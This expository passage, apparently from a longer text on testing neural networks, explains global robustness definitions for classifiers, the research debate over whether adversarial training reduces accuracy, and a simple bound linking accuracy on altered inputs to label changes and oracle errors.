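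Izza and Marques-Silva proved that a useful classifier can't be robust at every input. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) describes two weaker requirements that a useful network can meet everywhere. One limits how much the scores, rather than the label, may change between nearby inputs. The other adds an extra label for inputs where the network isn't robust, as Leino and colleagues do.

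Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use the network's confidence instead, a number between 0 and 1 calculated from its scores. Their definition requires the same label for any two nearby inputs if the network is confident about both:

d(x, y) ≤ ε, conf(x) > τ and conf(y) > τ ⇒ label(x) = label(y)

For example, a network may label a picture a dog with 95% confidence and a slightly altered copy a cat with 60%. With the confidence threshold τ at 80%, the definition allows this because the system can refuse to answer below the threshold. A passing test at a confident input then covers every input in the ball that the system answers, provided the required label is constant there. Athavale and colleagues verified networks with up to 500 ReLU units, compared with 15 for the earlier method. However, a network that is never confident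 also satisfies the definition, even though the system would then answer nothing.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered pictures than ordinarily trained ones, and researchers disagree about whether this is inevitable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training could improve accuracy when there were few training examples but reduced it on full data sets. They also calculated the loss of accuracy for an artificial problem in which one input nearly always matches the label and the others are weak evidence of it.

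Suppose a classifier must distinguish class A from class B using one strong input, which is right 95% of the time, and many weak inputs, whose average is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker can reverse the weak inputs but not the strong one. A typical A then looks exactly like an unaltered B whose strong input is wrong. Only 5% of Bs are exceptions of this kind, but a very accurate classifier has to get them right by relying on the weak inputs, so it gets the attacked As wrong. Typical cases are 95/5 = 19 times as common as exceptions, so a classifier with error rate e on unaltered inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19e, which is 19% for a classifier that is 99% accurate. A classifier that uses only the strong input is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

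Yang and colleagues, who had found that differently labelled pictures are well separated, attribute the loss of accuracy to the training methods instead. They added dropout, which switches off random units during training, to a robust training method on pictures of house numbers. Accuracy rose from 92.4% to 95.2% and robust accuracy from 51.4% to 55.2%, while an ordinary network with dropout reached an accuracy of 96.7%. At least part of the loss was therefore avoidable. But the altered digits weaken the argument from separation, because the gaps between labelled examples also contain pictures that people can label.

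Theoretical results from 2026 support both sides. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) studies two-label problems in which a classifier's border can take any shape. Under certain conditions on the data, the most robust classifier's border lies within a distance proportional to ε of the most accurate classifier's border if the latter border is smooth, and proportional to √ε if it has corners. This limits how far the border moves, but the loss of accuracy also depends on how many inputs lie between the two borders. In the example above, moving the border by 0.1 lowered accuracy by five percentage points because 5% of the inputs lay there. The guarantee for finite data also needs at least about (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples, where d is the number of values in each input. For MNIST digits and ε = 0.1, that is 10^1176 examples.

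*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, except in a special case, adversarial training in a model with bell-curve data loses a fixed amount of accuracy even with unlimited examples. The amount may depend on the size of the attack, so the two results are compatible. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) studies inputs so close to the border between classes that an attack can push them across. In its simple model, training on more of these inputs raises ordinary accuracy on them but lowers robust accuracy.

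Robust networks are still commonly less accurate than ordinary ones. Bunzel compared 184 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, and only two were more accurate, both by 0.4 percentage points. The average drop in accuracy was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, but 3.5 on CIFAR-10 when the attack had a small Euclidean limit. On ImageNet, the gap between ΔCLIP and ordinary CLIP was less than two points. The evidence is consistent with a loss that better training and more data can reduce, though some conflict between robustness and accuracy will remain for inputs near a border between categories.

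### What else the tester needs

*A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) connects robustness to correctness with a simple bound. Let α be the accuracy on original inputs, u the probability that a change alters the required label, and v the probability that it alters the network's label. The accuracy on changed inputs is then at least

α − u − v

because the network can be wrong on a changed input only if it was wrong before, the required label changed, or its own label did. If α is 95%, u is 2% and v is 3%, the accuracy is at least 90%. Robustness research is mostly about v.

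To keep u small, the specification must require a single label throughout each region. A specification for reading digits should therefore also cover shapes halfway between a 3 and a 5, for example by requiring the network to refuse to answer.

Measuring α requires a reliable oracle. Yang and colleagues found a house-number image that appears more than once in its dataset with different labels, and three such pairs in part of ImageNet. Any answer a network gives for these images is marked wrong on at least one copy. The opposite error, accepting a wrong answer, is more dangerous. If the oracle does this in 4% of tests, the true accuracy in the example is 91%, and the bound falls to 86%.

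All three numbers also depend on where the inputs come from. Yang and colleagues warn that tidy benchmarks can create a false sense of security, and that average accuracy can hide failures in a category with few pictures. A tester who wants a result for a rare category needs a subdomain for it, as with the rainy nights, with tests that resemble the inputs the system will receive in use.
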